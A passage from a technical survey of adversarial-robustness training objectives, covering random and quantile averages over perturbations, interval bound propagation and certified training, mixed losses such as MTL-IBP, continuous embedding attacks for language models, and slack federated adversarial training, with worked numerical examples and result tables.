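The theorem guarantees nearly stationary points of F, on average over the run. It does not cover the robust objective for a chosen ball, and this limit matters again when convergence proofs for federated clients reuse the result. For small γ, the inner problem is no longer concave and the method becomes a heuristic like PGD. Similarly, in experiments on handwritten digits, training with the penalty matched or beat FGSM and PGD training against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones. Training with the penalty took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as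 other adversarial methods.

### Averages that favour high losses

Averaging keeps the ball but draws perturbations from it at random. The plain average of the loss is what training with random noise minimises, and it gives rare, damaging perturbations almost no weight. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use the q-norm instead:

$$A_q=\big(\mathbb E[\ell^{\,q}]\big)^{1/q},\qquad q\ge1.$$

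At q = 1 this is the plain average, and as q grows the highest losses dominate. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, compare it with an exponential average due to Li and colleagues:

$$E_t=\frac1t\log\mathbb E\big[e^{t\ell}\big],\qquad t>0.$$

If the loss is 1 for half the perturbations and 3 for the rest, the plain average is 2. The q-norm is 2.80 at q = 10 and 2.98 at q = 100, and the exponential average is 2.93 at t = 10.

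Neither average can exceed the maximum M, since replacing every loss by M gives M, and both rise with their parameter. For s < t, Jensen's inequality gives (E[e^{sℓ}])^{t/s} ≤ E[e^{tℓ}], and taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E_s ≤ E_t. The same argument works for the q-norm. If the loss is continuous and the distribution covers the whole ball, both averages tend to M as the parameter grows, so they form rising lower bounds of the kind that epi-converge. The q-norm result does not extend to classification error, because an error confined to a set of probability zero does not affect the average.

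How fast the exponential average rises depends on how much of the ball has a high loss. Let m be the probability that a random perturbation has a loss of at least M − s. Ignoring all the others can only lower the expectation, so

$$\mathbb E[e^{t\ell}]\ge m\,e^{t(M-s)}\quad\text{and hence}\quad M-E_t\;\le\;s+\frac1t\log\frac1m.$$

For the q-norm, the same step gives A_q ≥ m^{1/q}(M − s), which is a multiplicative guarantee.

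In high dimensions m can be extremely small. If the points with near-maximum loss fill a cube one tenth as wide as the ball, then with CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates m = 10^−3072 and log(1/m) is about 7,070. Reducing the second term to 0.1 then requires t of about 70,000. Keeping the q-norm's factor m^{1/q} above 0.9 requires q above about 67,000.

The problem also occurs without narrow peaks, for example when the loss is linear in the input, depends equally on all 3,072 coordinates and can rise by up to 5 above its value at the original image. FGSM finds the full increase in one step. With uniform random perturbations, the exponential average exceeds the loss at the original image by only 0.014 at t = 10, 1.25 at t = 1,000 and 4.76 at t = 70,000.

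The average is also hard to compute. If training replaces the expectation with a mean over N random perturbations, the estimate of E_t lies between the highest sampled loss and that loss minus (log N)/t. For a million samples and t = 70,000, the difference is at most 0.0002. The estimate is then no better than random search, and the chance that any of the million samples lands in the cube is about 10^−3066. Robey and colleagues add that the gradient of the exponential average becomes unstable at large t when training deep networks.

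### Sampling where the loss is high

Rice and colleagues improve on this with *path sampling*. They draw perturbations with probability proportional to ℓ^u and raise u gradually from 0 to q, so that the samples move from the whole ball towards regions of high loss. The derivative of log E[ℓ^u] with respect to u is the expected value of log ℓ over perturbations drawn at that u. Integrating from 0 to q and dividing by q gives log A_q, so the estimate of A_q is the geometric mean of the sampled losses. They draw the samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient but adds random momentum.

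The table shows their estimates on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 0.03 per coordinate. Random sampling used 500 perturbations per image, and path sampling used 50 samples with ten gradient steps each.

| Training and estimate | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random sampling | 0.453 | 0.787 | 1.153 | 1.216 |
| Ordinary, path sampling | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 |
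| PGD, random sampling | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.761 |
| PGD, path sampling | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 |

A PGD attack reached an average loss of 18.142 on the ordinary network and 1.411 on the PGD-trained one. Even path sampling at q = 1,000 reached little more than a quarter of PGD's loss on the ordinary network. The random-sampling figure of 1.216 is within 1% of the average highest loss among the 500 random perturbations.

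The choice of q also changes which network looks better. At q = 1 the ordinary network has the lower loss, though its loss under PGD is about 13 times as high. At q = 10 the PGD-trained network already has the lower loss. A modest q can rank these two networks correctly while greatly underestimating the worst case, but it is not guaranteed to rank other pairs correctly.

Another of their experiments supports the explanation based on dimension. They replaced pixel changes with flips, small rotations, rescaling and cropping, which take only a few parameters. For an ordinary network at q = 1,000, random sampling gave 3.865 and path sampling gave 4.889. The estimated worst case was 5.625, but this is the highest loss found during sampling, so the true maximum may be higher.

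In training on handwritten digits with q = 1,000, replacing random sampling with path sampling lowered the network's loss under PGD from 3.488 to 1.646 for the same number of iterations. A network trained with PGD had a loss of 0.270. Training with these averages was difficult on CIFAR-10 because it needed so many samples.

### Ignoring a fraction of perturbations

A quantile ignores high losses that are rare enough. Robey and colleagues choose a tolerance ρ and count an example as an error only if the model misclassifies more than a fraction ρ of its random perturbations. For a general loss, they take the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. This *ρ-quantile loss* is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and it rises as ρ falls. At ρ = 0 it is the essential supremum, which equals the maximum if the loss is continuous and the distribution covers the ball.

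The quantile is hard to optimise directly, so their algorithm uses the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\ell-\alpha)\big]\Big\}.$$

CVaR lies between the quantile and the maximum. Using it turns the search over perturbations into a convex problem in one number, α, for any network. The training algorithm samples perturbations, adjusts α, and updates the model using the perturbations whose loss exceeds α.

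In high dimensions, even a tiny ρ removes most of the attacker's power. Robey and colleagues work out the case of two Gaussian classes with means at μ and −μ and Euclidean perturbations of length up to ε. The best linear classifier for tolerance ρ is the one that would be best against every perturbation of length v_ρ, where v_0 = ε and, for a fixed ρ > 0 and large dimension d,

$$v_\rho\approx\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt d}\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho).$$

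Here Φ is the normal distribution function. With d = 3,072, tolerating 1% of perturbations reduces the effective radius to 0.042ε. Tolerating one in a million still reduces it to 0.086ε.

The extra error compared with the best ordinary classifier shrinks as 1/√d for any fixed ρ > 0, but it does not vanish at ρ = 0. Robey and colleagues present this as an escape from the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but it also shows how little protection the criterion requires. In a fixed dimension, v_ρ rises continuously to ε as ρ falls to zero, but it gets close to ε only when ρ is exponentially small in d.

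Their CIFAR-10 results, with ε = 8/255, support the same conclusion. The "99% of perturbations" column gives the share of test images that each network classified correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations.

| Training | Unperturbed | 99% of perturbations | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Exponential average | 93.19% | 76.46% | 8.93% |
| q-norm | 85.07% | 74.76% | 3.24% |
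| PGD | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Quantile, through CVaR | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Quantile training did best on its own measure and kept nearly all the accuracy of ordinary training. But the network's robust error was at least 99.29%, while its error at ρ = 0.01 was 11.45%. The lower figure may be the relevant one for noise that nobody chooses maliciously, but the training offers no protection against an attacker who can follow gradients. As expected, a smaller ρ raised accuracy under attack and lowered ordinary accuracy.

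Robey's (2024) dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, includes this method and also applies quantiles to whole data distributions, for models that must work on distributions not seen in training.

### Correcting the quantile objective

In *It Begins with a Boundary*, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) found another flaw in the quantile criterion by studying the shape of its solutions. A model can misclassify a training input itself and still incur zero loss, provided that it classifies most of the surrounding perturbations correctly. They draw a classifier whose decision region has a thin spike reaching exactly to a data point of the other class. The model misclassifies the point, but the quantile loss is zero because the spike fills less than a fraction ρ of the ball around it.

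Their correction takes the larger of two losses on each example:

$$\max\big\{\text{error at }x,\ \text{error at tolerance }\rho\big\}.$$

The original input is one of the allowed perturbations, so the corrected loss remains a lower bound on the worst-case error and is at least as close to it as the quantile loss is. Averaged over the data, the corrected loss equals the ordinary error plus the share of inputs that are classified correctly but for which more than a fraction ρ of perturbations cause an error. Bungert and colleagues interpret the second term as a kind of perimeter, because only inputs near the decision boundary contribute to it.

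The correction does not make the hard threshold at ρ well behaved. For example, suppose two data points have different labels and overlapping balls, and ρ is 0.9 times the share of each ball that lies in the overlap. A classifier can divide the overlap into fine stripes, about half for each class. For each point, only about half the overlap is then misclassified, which is within the tolerance, so the corrected loss is zero. Because the classifier can give each input in the overlap only one label, at least one of the two points must count as an error under the worst-case criterion. The stripes can also be made finer indefinitely, and their limit is an even mixture of the two labels, which is not a classifier.

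Replacing the hard threshold with the ramp min(P/ρ, 1), where P is the fraction of perturbations that the model misclassifies, removes part of the difficulty. The ramp lies between the error at tolerance ρ and the worst-case error, and it equals CVaR for classification error. Bungert and colleagues prove that, with the ramp, a minimiser exists among all two-class classifiers for both the original and the corrected objective. For the hard threshold, they prove this only for classifiers that may output values between 0 and 1.

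They also use Γ-convergence, another name for epi-convergence, to establish what happens at the two ends of the scale. As ρ falls to zero, the minimum of the ramp objective converges to the minimum robust error, with or without the correction. The minimisers are guaranteed to converge only if, around each x, the perturbation distribution gives positive probability to every set that has positive probability under the data. A finite training set with uniform perturbations fails this condition, because each training input has positive probability in the data but zero probability under a uniform distribution.

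As the ramp's parameter ρ grows beyond 1, the ramp shrinks towards zero and the corrected objective tends to the ordinary error. The uncorrected objective does not become the ordinary error for any ρ, so it does not connect ordinary and adversarial training. These results concern exact minimisation over classifiers of any shape, so they do not show that a network trained by gradient descent behaves the same way.

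### How much data a tolerance saves

Robey and colleagues also argue that tolerating a few errors reduces the amount of data needed. For any threshold ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, they construct a class of models for which learning at any tolerance ρ from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀ takes about as many examples as ordinary learning. At ρ = 0, the same class needs more examples, by a factor proportional to log₂(1/ρ₀). This logarithm is about 7 for ρ₀ = 0.01 and about 20 for ρ₀ = 0.000001.

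In the construction, the models make errors in tiny regions around several well-separated inputs. At ρ = 0 every region counts as a robust error, so the class can produce every possible pattern of robust errors, and ruling out bad models takes more data. At ρ ≥ ρ₀ the regions are too small to count. But the class depends on ρ₀, and the result does not cover tolerances between 0 and ρ₀. The result therefore proves that some problems become easier at a given tolerance, but leaves open whether most do.

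Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, show that a positive tolerance does not always make a class learnable by a *proper* learner, which must return a model from the class, as ordinary training does. The *VC dimension* of a class measures its complexity as the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension is enough for the model with the fewest training errors to do nearly as well as possible on new data. But for every ρ from 0 up to but not including 1, the paper constructs a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn at tolerance ρ.

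In their construction, every model misclassifies a shared region that fills exactly a fraction ρ of each ball, which uses up the tolerance. Misclassifying even a tiny additional region of a ball then makes the example count as an error, just as at ρ = 0. For any proper learner and sample size, there is a class of this kind and a data distribution on which the learner fails. Some model in the class has zero error at tolerance ρ, but with probability at least 1/7 the learner returns one whose error exceeds 1/8.

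The obstacle is again the hard threshold. Raman and colleagues prove that minimising the training loss works for every class of finite VC dimension if the loss changes gradually with P, as the ramp does. For the ramp, their bound on the number of examples grows roughly as 1/ρ². For the earlier harmful region, which has probability 10^−3072, the ramp counts the region in full only when ρ is that small, and the bound is then around 10^6144 examples.

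A ramp can also be used in a proof, even if no one trains on it. Suppose training minimises the error at a stricter tolerance ρ* < ρ. A ramp that rises from 0 at P = ρ* to 1 at P = ρ lies between the two error counts, and its training average is close to its true average for every model in the class. The trained model's error at ρ is therefore at most the best achievable error at ρ*, plus a term that vanishes with more data. The number of examples needed to keep this term small grows roughly as 1/(ρ − ρ*)².

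The same argument applies to adversarial training. If training exactly minimises the worst-case error on enough examples, the resulting model's error at tolerance ρ on new data is close to or below the lowest worst-case error of any model in the class. This holds for any distribution over the allowed perturbations, which need not be known during training. The guarantee requires minimising the worst-case error itself, so it does not extend to training with PGD.

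## Upper bounds on the worst case and mixtures of both bounds

An attack, a random average and a quantile all estimate the worst-case loss from below. *Certified training* instead computes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss at each step and trains the network to lower it. The usual method is *interval bound propagation* (IBP), which replaces each input value with the range it may take and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer.

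### An interval in a small network

A linear layer treats the centre of a range like any other input and multiplies the radii by |W|, its weight matrix with the minus signs removed. A ReLU replaces negative endpoints with zero. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units,

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad d=h_1-h_2-2.5,$$

where d is the wrong class's score minus the correct class's. At x = (1, 0), d is −2.5, so the network classifies the input correctly. With ε = 1, the intervals are:

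1. **Inputs.** x₁ lies between 0 and 2, and x₂ between −1 and 1.
2. **Linear layer.** Both sums have centre 1 and radius 2, so they lie between −1 and 3.
3. **ReLU.** Both hidden units lie between 0 and 3.
4. **Output.** d is highest when h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 0, which gives d ≤ 0.5.

The bound is positive, so it cannot certify the input, yet no allowed perturbation causes an error. If x₂ is positive, the two sums differ by 2x₂. A ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so h₁ − h₂ is at most 2x₂, and so at most 2. If x₂ is zero or negative, h₁ − h₂ is at most 0. The exact maximum of d is therefore −0.5, reached at (1, 1). The worst-case loss is 0.47, and the interval loss is 0.97.

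The ranges for the individual hidden units are exact, so all the looseness comes from step 4. There, the interval calculation combines the first unit's maximum of 3 with the second unit's minimum of 0, although no single input produces both. The first unit reaches 3 only at (2, 1), where the second equals 1. In a deeper network, later layers start from ranges that are already too wide.

Having more than two classes adds another source of looseness. Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, prove that maximizing the score difference (the wrong class's score minus the correct class's) separately for each wrong class gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Suppose each of two wrong classes can come within 0.1 of the correct class's score, but only when the other wrong class is 2 below the correct class. If no perturbation gives a higher loss,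 the worst-case loss is log(1 + e^−0.1 + e^−2), or 0.71, while the bound is log(1 + 2e^−0.1), or 1.03. This looseness affects training but not certification, since a network is robust exactly when every difference stays negative.

### Why certificates cost accuracy

Even a loose upper bound gives a valid certificate, but training on it penalises networks whose robustness depends on cancellation. Near x = (1, 0) in the example, both hidden units are active and d = 2x₂ − 2.5. The first input affects d by +1 through one unit and −1 through the other, so its total effect is zero. Interval bounds add the magnitudes of the two effects, which gives d a radius of 4ε when the true radius is 2ε.

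Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the true radius to the interval radius *tightness*. It is 0.5 here, and 1 when the intervals are exact. For a two-layer linear network, they prove that the intervals are exact for every input box if and only if, for each input and output, all paths through the hidden units have effects of the same sign. In the example, x₂ meets this condition but x₁ does not.

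The condition for exact intervals is strict. In a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, only 19 of the 100 overall input–output effects can have their signs chosen freely if the intervals are to be exact. Random networks are far from meeting this condition. In a two-layer linear network with random weights, expected tightness is inversely proportional to the square root of the width and is about 0.056 at 500 hidden units. Expected tightness also falls exponentially with depth.

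Interval training raises tightness by removing cancellation, which restricts what the network can compute. Mao and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. After PGD training, tightness was 0.001 and ordinary accuracy was 81.2%. After interval training, tightness was 0.803, ordinary accuracy was 63.0%, and certified accuracy was 51.3%. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes the class.

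In their experiments, interval-certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and fell as more were added, whereas widening the network kept improving it, with diminishing returns. A deeper network could represent more functions, but training also had to remove more cancellation to keep the bounds small.

### Tighter bounds that train worse

A tighter bound seems the obvious remedy. The DeepZ relaxation keeps track of how each hidden unit depends on the inputs. If a ReLU's argument a ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, DeepZ confines the output to the strip between λa and λ(a − l), where λ = u/(u − l). In the example λ is 0.75, so

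$$h_1-h_2\;\le\;0.75\,(x_1+x_2+1)-0.75\,(x_1-x_2)\;=\;1.5\,x_2+0.75\;\le\;2.25.$$

Then d is at most −0.25, which certifies the input that the intervals could not.

Training on tighter relaxations has often produced networks with lower certified accuracy. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five relaxations on handwritten digits with ε = 0.3 in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They first measured each relaxation's tightness on an ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε. They then trained a convolutional network with each relaxation and certified it with that same relaxation.

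| Relaxation | Area under curve | Certified after training | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

This could not happen between IBP and hBox with a perfect optimiser. The hBox bounds are strictly tighter, so hBox certifies every example that IBP certifies on the same network, and its best achievable certified accuracy is at least as high. The loss of certified accuracy must come from gradient descent failing to find the parameters that achieve this best value.

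Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the bounds. The first is discontinuity. CROWN uses one of two lower bounds for a ReLU, zero or the argument itself, depending on which end of the argument's range is farther from zero. In their example, a hidden unit computes ReLU(x + w) for x between −1 and 1, and the output adds 1. For w from −1 to 0, CROWN's lower bound on the output is 1, which is exact. Just above w = 0, CROWN switches to the argument itself and the bound drops to nearly 0, a jump that the gradient on either side does not reflect.

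The second property, *sensitivity*, measures how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the first layer's weights. Interval bounds are piecewise linear in those weights. But DeepZ's λ is a ratio of quantities that depend on the weights, and later layers multiply and add such ratios. With three linear layers of 100 units each, the result can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

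The table fits this account, but the relaxations also differ in other ways, so it does not isolate the effect of the two properties. A more direct test used loosened versions of IBP. One widened every range by 1 on each side before each ReLU and reached 80.0% certified accuracy. Another widened the ranges by less but in many small jumps, which made it strictly tighter but discontinuous. Its certified accuracy varied widely across four runs and averaged 57.0%. With far fewer jumps, the discontinuous version reached 81.8%, so the benefit of the extra tightness outweighed the harm from a few discontinuities.

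The pattern has exceptions. On a fully connected network for pictures of clothing, CROWN-IBP (R) reached 41.1%, compared with 40.4% for IBP, despite being discontinuous and sensitive. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but fixing one property tended to worsen another, and none of the modified versions outperformed IBP.

### When interval training converges

Interval training has a convergence guarantee in one restricted setting. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, study a two-layer ReLU network for two classes, with random initial weights and a fixed second layer. They assume infinitely small gradient steps and training inputs that never become parallel under any allowed perturbation. If ε is small enough and the network wide enough, then with high probability training reaches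 a point where the intervals certify every training example. The interval bounds may still be loose at that point, but they are enough to prove that the robust error on the training data is zero.

The requirement on ε comes from two opposing effects of width. In a wider network, each weight needs to move less to reduce the loss. As long as the weights stay near their initial values, the loss falls exponentially. But the initial interval loss grows with ε times the square root of the width. If ε is too large, this growth cancels the benefit and the proof fails at every width.

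The experiments fit this. When networks were trained to distinguish handwritten 2s from 5s with ε = 0.04, the certified training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden units. At larger ε, training settled at random guessing. The theorem does not cover practical methods, which raise ε gradually from zero, or performance on new data.

### Mixing the two bounds

PGD training tends to give accurate networks that verifiers cannot certify, while interval training gives certifiable networks with poor accuracy. Recent methods combine them. Let A be the loss that an attack finds on an example and I the interval loss, so that the worst-case loss lies between A and I. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, call a family of losses *expressive* if one setting moves it continuously, without decreasing, from A at 0 to I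 at 1. Three members of this class are:

- **MTL-IBP** averages the losses, (1 − α)A + αI.
- **CC-IBP** averages the score differences first, weighting those at the attacked point by 1 − α and their interval bounds by α, and then computes the loss.
- **SABR** propagates a smaller box, with radius λε, placed around the attacked point and shifted if necessary to fit inside the original ball.

Since each family starts at or below the worst-case loss, ends at or above it and has no jumps, some setting gives exactly the worst-case loss on any one example. For MTL-IBP, when A and I differ, that setting is

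$$\alpha^*=\frac{\text{worst-case loss}-A}{I-A}.$$

In the small network above, suppose a weak attack takes one step of 0.75 and stops at (1, 0.75), where d = −1 and A = 0.31. The worst-case loss is 0.47 and I is 0.97, so MTL-IBP is exact, meaning it equals the worst-case loss, at α ≈ 0.24. CC-IBP is exact at α = 1/3, since (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(0.5) = −0.5, the worst-case value of d. SABR is exact at λ = 1/8. Its box then excludes the true worst point, (1, 1), but the interval bounds happen to be loose by just enough to give the worst-case loss.

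The right α varies between examples. A second example, with A = 0.10, a worst-case loss of 0.90 and I = 1.10, has α* = 0.8. With α = 0.5 for both, MTL-IBP gives 0.64 on the first example, which is too high, and 0.60 on the second, which is too low. The mixture's average over a dataset can therefore be above or below the robust objective R, depending on how many examples resemble each of these two. One α might match R exactly at the current parameters, but the next update changes A, I and the worst-case loss by different amounts. A fixed α therefore gives neither a lower-bound nor an upper-bound surrogate.

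A weaker guarantee survives. Let D(θ) be the average of I − A over the data. The MTL-IBP objective is at most (1 − α)D below R and at most αD above it. If θ̂ minimises the mixture to within η and θ* minimises R, the argument used earlier for one-sided bounds gives

$$R(\hat\theta)\;\le\;R(\theta^*)+(1-\alpha)\,D(\hat\theta)+\alpha\,D(\theta^*)+\eta.$$

Training can measure D(θ̂), but not D(θ*). The mixture's value is not a certificate, so certification requires a separate verifier after training. The usual choice is *branch and bound*, which splits the problem into parts by fixing ReLU units as active or inactive, then bounds each part.

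Choosing the setting at which the mixture comes closest to the worst-case loss does not give the best network. De Palma and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a range of settings and estimated the worst-case loss on held-out images by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each score difference. They took the best network to be the one with the lowest sum of ordinary and estimated worst-case loss. At ε = 2/255, the best networks came from mixtures that overestimated the branch-and-bound loss. That loss is itself an upper bound, so these mixtures also overestimated the true worst case. At ε = 8/255, the best mixtures underestimated the branch-and-bound loss, so they may have been above or below the true worst case.

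One reason may be that the interval term makes the network easier to verify as well as estimating the loss, and only a little of it may be needed. For MTL-IBP, the best trade-offs had α between 0.001 and 0.01 at ε = 2/255, and near 0.5 at 8/255. SABR fits this explanation. In the four-layer comparison by Mao and colleagues at 2/255, its tightness was only 0.182, but its certified accuracy was 57.7%, against 51.3% for full interval training, and its ordinary accuracy was 12.6 points higher.

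Mixtures can also protect single-step training from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network withstands FGSM but not PGD. If a network's loss rises steeply between the input and the corner of the ball, its intervals tend to be wide, and the interval term penalises wide intervals even when FGSM misses the rise. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, prevented this overfitting on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 24/255 by adding an interval term to FGSM training.

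Their 18-layer residual network also exposed a limit of MTL-IBP. Interval losses grow so large in deep networks that a small α barely reduces them and a larger one makes training unstable. Even when tuned for certification, MTL-IBP gained almost no interval-certified accuracy at 8/255. Exp-IBP, which multiplies A^(1−α) by I^α instead of averaging A and I, reached nearly 20% but lost accuracy under attack.

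### Certified accuracy in 2026

The best recent results come from adding a *teacher*, a network already trained with PGD, whose outputs guide the network being certified. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist, which combines CC-IBP with a penalty for departing from the teacher's internal features. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) proposed AD-CERT, which replaces A in MTL-IBP with the divergence between the teacher's prediction on the original image and the new network's prediction on the attacked one.

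After that replacement, the lower bound no longer holds either. Suppose the teacher gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.8 and the new network gives it 0.99 throughout the ball. The worst-case loss is 0.01, but the divergence is 0.43.

The table shows the figures that Melis and colleagues collected, partly from an existing benchmark. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

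| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

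At 2/255, mixing raised certified accuracy by about eight points and ordinary accuracy by more than ten compared with pure interval training. At 8/255, where perturbations can be four times as large, mixing barely helped, with the certified accuracies of all five methods within 0.56 points of each other. SortNet, a specialised architecture whose output cannot change faster than its input, reaches 40.39% at 8/255 but does worse than the mixtures in the other two columns.

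The differences among the last three rows are too small to establish a ranking. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, almost five points below the published figure. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues also say that tuning directly on the evaluation images seems to be standard practice, and such tuning can inflate small gains.

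The comparison between AD-CERT and its teacher at 8/255 shows most clearly how much accuracy is lost to make certification possible. The teacher had 73.55% ordinary accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. AD-CERT's accuracy was about 20 points lower on ordinary images and five points lower under attack, but its true robust accuracy on the evaluated images must lie between 35.84%, the certified figure, and 36.69%, its accuracy under AutoAttack.

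### Relaxing the allowed changes

Another kind of relaxation enlarges the set of perturbations. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each into a vector called an *embedding*. Edits to the text replace, add or remove whole tokens, so the allowed changes are discrete and a gradient method cannot search them in small steps. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) instead trains against small continuous changes to the embeddings, and the resulting vectors need not correspond to any token.

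Let T be the set of allowed token changes, expressed as embeddings, and C the continuous set. If C contains T, then

$$\max_{e\in T}\ell(\theta;e,y)\;\le\;\max_{e\in C}\ell(\theta;e,y),$$

so exact maximisation over C gives an upper bound on the worst token change. Without containment there is no such guarantee. Suppose a token has two allowed replacements, at distances 0.5 and 3 from its embedding, with losses of 0.9 and 2.0. A ball of radius 1 contains only the nearer one. If the highest loss in the ball is 1.4, it covers that replacement but not the other.

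A radius of 3 would restore the bound for both replacements, but the ball would also include many vectors that no text can produce. Training against those vectors could reduce accuracy, as loose intervals do. Token insertions need separate treatment because they change the length of the sequence, which puts the result outside any ball around the original embeddings.

In practice, training uses a gradient attack on C, which does not guarantee an upper bound even when C contains every token change. The attack might stop at a loss of 0.7, below the nearer replacement's loss of 0.9. On another example, it might find a vector with a higher loss than any token change. The surrogate can therefore be above or below the worst token-level loss, and token-level attacks are needed to test whether such training protects against real changes of text.

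Interval propagation could give a valid bound, starting from the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all allowed replacements. But that box would be wide if the embeddings were far apart, and the bounds would loosen further with every layer.

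## Down-weighting high-loss clients: the slack objective

The relaxations so far change what the attacker may do to a single example. Federated training can instead keep the attack the same and change how much weight each client gets. In Slack Federated Adversarial Training (SFAT; Zhu et al., ICLR 2023), the server gives extra weight in each round to the clients with the lowest adversarial loss and less to the rest.

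### Why local attacks might drive clients apart

Each client computes its perturbations on its own copy of the model. After a few local steps, that copy is already biased towards the client's own data, so the perturbations are too, and training on them may push the copy further from the others. Zhu and colleagues conjectured that this happens. In support, they trained five clients on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, and found that client drift grew as they raised ε from 1/255 to 4/255. They also split points in a plane between two clients and plotted the decision boundary that one client learned. They judged the boundary to be more biased towards that client's points when training included attacks.

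Stronger attacks also raise the loss and lengthen the gradient steps, so client models can end up further from their average even if their updates don't differ more in direction. The SVHN result is therefore consistent with the conjecture but doesn't rule out this explanation.

The conjecture also fails for some models. One example is a logistic regression with a single weight w and the input x = 1 for every example. On one client 88% of the labels are positive, and on the other 12% are. Ordinary training gives local optima of about 2.0 and −2.0. An attacker with ε = 0.3 can lower the correct class's score by 0.3|w| on every example. This penalises large weights on both clients, so the optima move closer together, to about 1.7 and −1.7. If attacks widen the differences between neural networks, the cause must be something this linear model lacks.

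### The objective

Let $L_k$ be the average worst-case loss on client k, which holds $N_k$ of the N examples. Zhu and colleagues write L for the robust objective, called R above. It is the sum of the *weighted client losses*, $a_k=(N_k/N)L_k$. Sort these from smallest to largest, let A be the sum of the K̂ smallest, and let B be the sum of the rest. The slack objective is

$$L^\alpha=(1+\alpha)A+(1-\alpha)B=L-\alpha(B-A),\qquad 0\le\alpha<1,\quad \hat K\le K/2.$$

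The limit on K̂ makes this a lower bound. If at most half the clients are in A, each of them can be paired with a client in B whose weighted loss is at least as large, and any unpaired clients in B only increase its total. So B ≥ A and L^α ≤ L. Without the limit the bound can fail, since four of five clients can easily have a larger total loss than the fifth.

The slack relaxes the weighting of clients, since α appears only outside the maximum. Zhu and colleagues describe it as relaxing the inner maximisation, but every client still searches the same ball with the same number of PGD steps, and $L_k$ keeps its definition.

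PGD can underestimate a client's worst-case loss. Applying the slack to PGD's losses still gives a lower bound on L, but the slack also ranks clients by these losses. If the attack fails on one client, as in catastrophic overfitting, that client reports a low loss and receives extra weight.

### How far the minimiser can be from the best model

Collecting terms differently gives

$$L^\alpha=(1-\alpha)L+2\alpha A.$$

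Since losses are never negative, neither is A, and therefore

$$(1-\alpha)L\;\le\;L^\alpha\;\le\;L.$$

This is the proportional bound from earlier with c = 1 − α, so an exact minimiser of L^α has a robust objective at most 1/(1 − α) times the best possible. Zhu and colleagues mostly use α = 1/6 or α = 1/11, which gives factors of 1.2 and 1.1. At α = 0.9 the factor would be 10.

They call the slack objective a function that "asymptotically approaches the original goal", and the two-sided bound makes that phrase precise. The factor tends to 1 as α falls to zero, for any network and however much the clients differ. But their main experiments keep α constant, so the bound for that α applies. If the client losses are computed with PGD, the same bound holds relative to the average loss that PGD finds, which may be well below L.

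### A larger K̂ raises the bound

Suppose five clients hold equal amounts of data and have losses of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. Each loss counts for a fifth, so L = 1.20. With K̂ = 1, A is 0.16 and B is 1.04, and at α = 1/6

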